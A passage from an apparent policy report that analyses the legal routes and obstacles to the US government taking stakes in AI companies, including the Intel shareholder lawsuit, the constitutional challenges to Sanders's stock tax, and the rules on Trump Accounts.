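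Congress could make such deals easier. In the spring, Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill to renew the Defense Production Act and add the power to take stakes in companies. The act was due for renewal by September 30. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) objected that the bill would give future administrations the same power.

Officials would take a much larger legal risk if they demanded shares in return for an export license. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids charging a fee for considering a license application. The golden share in U.S. Steel is not a helpful precedent, because officials obtained it while reviewing a foreign takeover, and no foreign company is trying to buy OpenAI.

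### The lawsuit over Intel's shares

The main court challenge to these deals comes from Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder who sued Lutnick, the Commerce Department and Intel's directors in March 2026. In his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), he argues that no law allows the government to own stock in Intel "or any publicly held company", so the contract is void and the court should cancel the shares. His claim about every public company is too broad, because some agencies can own equity. His stronger argument is that nothing in the CHIPS Act mentions taking shares from grant recipients.

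The government's best answer is probably that the act lets the commerce secretary make agreements on terms he considers appropriate. Paisner could reply that Congress rejected the amendment by Sanders and Warren that would have required shares in return for subsidies. But courts usually give little weight to failed amendments, and Congress may have wanted to leave the choice to the secretary.

Paisner also accuses the directors of giving away stock for money Intel was already entitled to. By June 2025 the company had received $2.2 billion of its main grant and was waiting for another $850 million it had earned. But most of the remaining grant still depended on completing factories, so Intel gained something if the deal released that money early. Paisner also objects to the voting agreement, because it gave the directors control over the government's votes when they could have issued nonvoting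 shares.

Internal documents support his claim that officials put Intel under pressure. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to think that "this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but warned of consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants.

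In April the Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware's Court of Chancery to federal court, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported. Intel is asking for the case to be dismissed, and a judge will hear it on December 10. The court could dismiss the case without deciding whether the stake was legal, because Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf and must first show that the company's directors could not fairly decide whether to sue.

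In 2015 a federal judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand a government stake in AIG in return for a rescue loan. He awarded no damages because the company would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017 because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue.

If Paisner wins on the question of the government's authority, officials will find it much harder to take shares under laws that mention only grants. The ruling would matter less for a gift from OpenAI, because Altman proposed the idea himself and would have trouble claiming that officials forced him.

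### Whether a tax in stock is an excise or a direct tax

The Constitution allows Congress to impose excise taxes if they apply at the same rate throughout the country, but it requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from that rule, but Sanders's tax is on shares, not income.

Apportionment would make the tax unworkable. Mississippi has nearly 1% of the country's population, so AI companies there would owe about $60 billion of a $7 trillion tax, although no leading developer is based in the state. The American Constitution Society (2019) calls the rule "nonsensical" for a tax on wealth and describes it as a compromise between northern and southern states rather than a considered principle. A court that found the tax to be direct would still have to apply the rule.

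Sanders's bill calls the levy an "excise tax on systemically important AI activity". Courts look at what a tax does as well as its name, but there are good precedents for his description:

- In *Hylton v. United States* (1796), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on carriages as an excise, although it fell on people who owned them.
- In *Spreckels Sugar Refining Co. v. McClain* (1904), it upheld an excise on sugar refiners with gross receipts above $250,000 a year. Sanders's tax also applies to one kind of business above a revenue threshold.
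- In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), it upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation, even though Congress based the amount on income that it could not then have taxed directly.

From 1916 to 1926, Congress also charged companies an excise tax for doing business, based on the value of their capital stock. The rate was at most $1 per $1,000, far less than the half of a company in Sanders's plan, but the tax was calculated in a similar way.

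Opponents can rely on *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895), in which the Supreme Court treated taxes on personal property and the income from it as direct taxes. The Sixteenth Amendment overturned that for income but not for property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the court upheld a tax on the undistributed foreign profits of American-owned companies but left open whether Congress could tax people's holdings or wealth without apportioning the tax among the states by population. Four of the nine justices expressed doubts about taxing gains that people have not yet received.

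Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose article inspired the bill, admit that "in economic effect it is likely to be viewed as a property tax". Any company over the threshold owes half of its stock, whether its AI sales are $201 million or $50 billion. The follow-on tax is easier to defend as an excise because it applies when a company issues shares, an event Congress taxed for decades until 1965.

Scholars who favor taxing wealth think the risk is manageable. Brooks and Gamage (2021), in *Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, conclude that the risk should be "minimal" if Congress drafts the law carefully. But they wrote before *Moore*, which suggests that several justices would be harder to persuade.

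### Whether it is a tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair value for private property it takes for public use. If a court applied this requirement to Sanders's bill, the Treasury would owe about $7 trillion for $7 trillion of stock, which would make the plan pointless. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* calls the bill's tax a "euphemism for confiscation". The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says more cautiously that companies or their shareholders may challenge the tax.

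Ordinary taxes are not takings, even when they are high. In *Houck v. Little River Drainage District* (1915), the Supreme Court said it would intervene only if a charge was so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscation. A government can also collect tax in something other than cash. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely heavily on *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the court allowed Maryland to collect a tenth of oyster packers' empty shells to restore its oyster beds.

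The oyster case is a weaker precedent than they suggest. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to set aside to support prices. In one year the required share was 47%, close to what Sanders wants from AI companies. The government cited the oyster case, but Chief Justice John Roberts answered that "raisins are not like oysters", because the growers had produced the raisins, while Maryland had owned the wild oysters before anyone caught them.

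Sanders's bill declares AI a "public resource", which would make it more like the state-owned oysters that *Horne* distinguished from privately owned raisins. But the Supreme Court has said that a government cannot turn private property into public property just by declaring it public. His supporters would do better to argue that *Horne* was about a marketing program rather than a tax, and that existing shareholders would keep every share they owned. Bearer-Friend and Polcz make the second argument, noting that new shares only dilute the old ones. A judge may find that distinction unconvincing when the old shares lose half of their value and votes.

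Another dispute is whether stock is enough like money to be taxed without compensation. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a majority of the justices thought the takings rule did not apply to a general duty to pay money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz infer that the government can tax interchangeable assets but must pay for specific ones, though they admit that no court has decided which kind publicly traded stock is. Nvidia's shares have a market price and are easy to sell, but OpenAI's are not publicly traded. The bill is also harder to defend because it does not let companies pay in cash or even in shares they have bought back.

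According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz's summary, Glogower (2024) identifies three features that help courts tell a tax from a taking. Taxes usually apply to a broad group, do not target a particular piece of property, and pay for the general welfare. Sanders's tax does reasonably well on general welfare, since the money could pay for almost anything that helps the public. It does worse on breadth because it covers one industry, and worst on not targeting particular property because each company must hand over its own stock.

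The taking argument therefore looks like the more serious threat to the bill. Congress could reduce the risk by letting companies pay in cash and lowering the rate. Bearer-Friend and Polcz originally described "broad, but low-level, holdings" across the industry, which would be easier to defend than a 50% stake in each company. A cash tax on AI sales would be even safer. According to the Reuters explainer, Anthropic has said it is exploring a "digital dividend", which would use taxes on the AI sector to pay Americans.

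Calling the levy a tax would also help the government during litigation. Federal law generally stops taxpayers from suing to block a tax before paying it. AI companies might therefore have to issue the shares first and then sue to get them back, and the Commission could vote the shares for years in the meantime.

The way the Commission's members would be chosen raises a separate constitutional problem. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that leaders of Congress could not appoint officials who carry out federal law. Sanders would have the president appoint the commissioners, but only from lists supplied by congressional leaders. A court could find that this gives the leaders too much control, though it might strike down the list requirement and leave the tax in place.

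Avi-Yonah thinks the government's power over the companies matters more than the revenue, and would prefer a golden share. He also suggests regulating AI companies like public utilities, as American governments have long regulated railroads and electricity suppliers. That would still need legislation, but Congress could control what the companies do without taking half of their stock.

### What fits in a Trump Account

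The 2025 tax law limits investments to broad, low-cost funds. It bars funds that follow a single industry, which rules out a fund of AI shares, and funds that charge more than 0.1% a year. Contributions must normally be in cash, so OpenAI could not deposit its shares directly.

Bessent's plan to seed the accounts could work without changing these rules if somebody sold the shares first. The law lets charities and governments give money through the Treasury to large groups of children, such as everyone born in a certain year. These gifts do not count toward the $5,000 that families and others can normally contribute to an account each year. Michael and Susan Dell promised $6.25 billion for the accounts in December 2025, enough to give 25 million children $250 each.

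The OpenAI Foundation, unlike OpenAI itself, is a charity. It could sell OpenAI shares worth $42.6 billion, nearly a fifth of its stake, and give the cash to every American child with an account. If all American children had one, each would get about $580. The foundation would have to show that the gift suited its charitable purpose. Congress would not have to pass a law, but the gift would not give the public any OpenAI shares.

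If the government received the shares and sold them, Congress would probably have to appropriate the proceeds for the accounts, unless Bessent's lawyers could rely on the Treasury's gift law. In either case, extending these contributions to adults would require a new law, since only children can receive them under current law.

### Which routes need a vote

| Route | New law needed? | Main difficulty |
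|---|---|---|
| Donated shares that the Treasury sells to reduce the debt | No | No AI dividend |
| Donated shares that the government keeps | Probably | Existing gift laws have narrow purposes |
| Shares in exchange for a grant or loan | Not always | Few existing programs fit AI developers |
| Cash from a charity for Trump Accounts | No | Children would own index funds, not a stake in AI companies |
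| A fund of AI shares in Trump Accounts | Yes | The 2025 law bars funds that follow one industry |
| A yearly AI dividend from government-owned shares | Yes, almost certainly | Congress must release the money |
| Sanders's tax in stock | Yes | The courts may call it a taking |

The Constitution requires tax bills to begin in the House, so Sanders's Senate bill could not become law on its own, even if the Senate supported it. Supporters would have to introduce a House version or add the tax to another House bill.

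Supporters might then be able to use reconciliation, a process that lets some tax and spending bills pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But senators can remove parts of a reconciliation bill that affect the budget only incidentally. The stock transfer might survive, but the break-ups and the rules that let public directors put safety ahead of profit probably would not. Sanders could end up with the money but much less of the control he wants.

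In November 2026, voters elected a new House and about a third of the Senate. Sanders's term lasts until January 2031, so he can reintroduce his bill once the new members take office.

After the elections, Trump can still veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Sanders would therefore need either Trump's support or many Republican votes to pass a compulsory 50% stake. A fund for donated shares has a better chance because Trump might sign it, but its sponsors would have to win over Republicans who dislike government ownership or Democrats who suspect that OpenAI wants favors in return.
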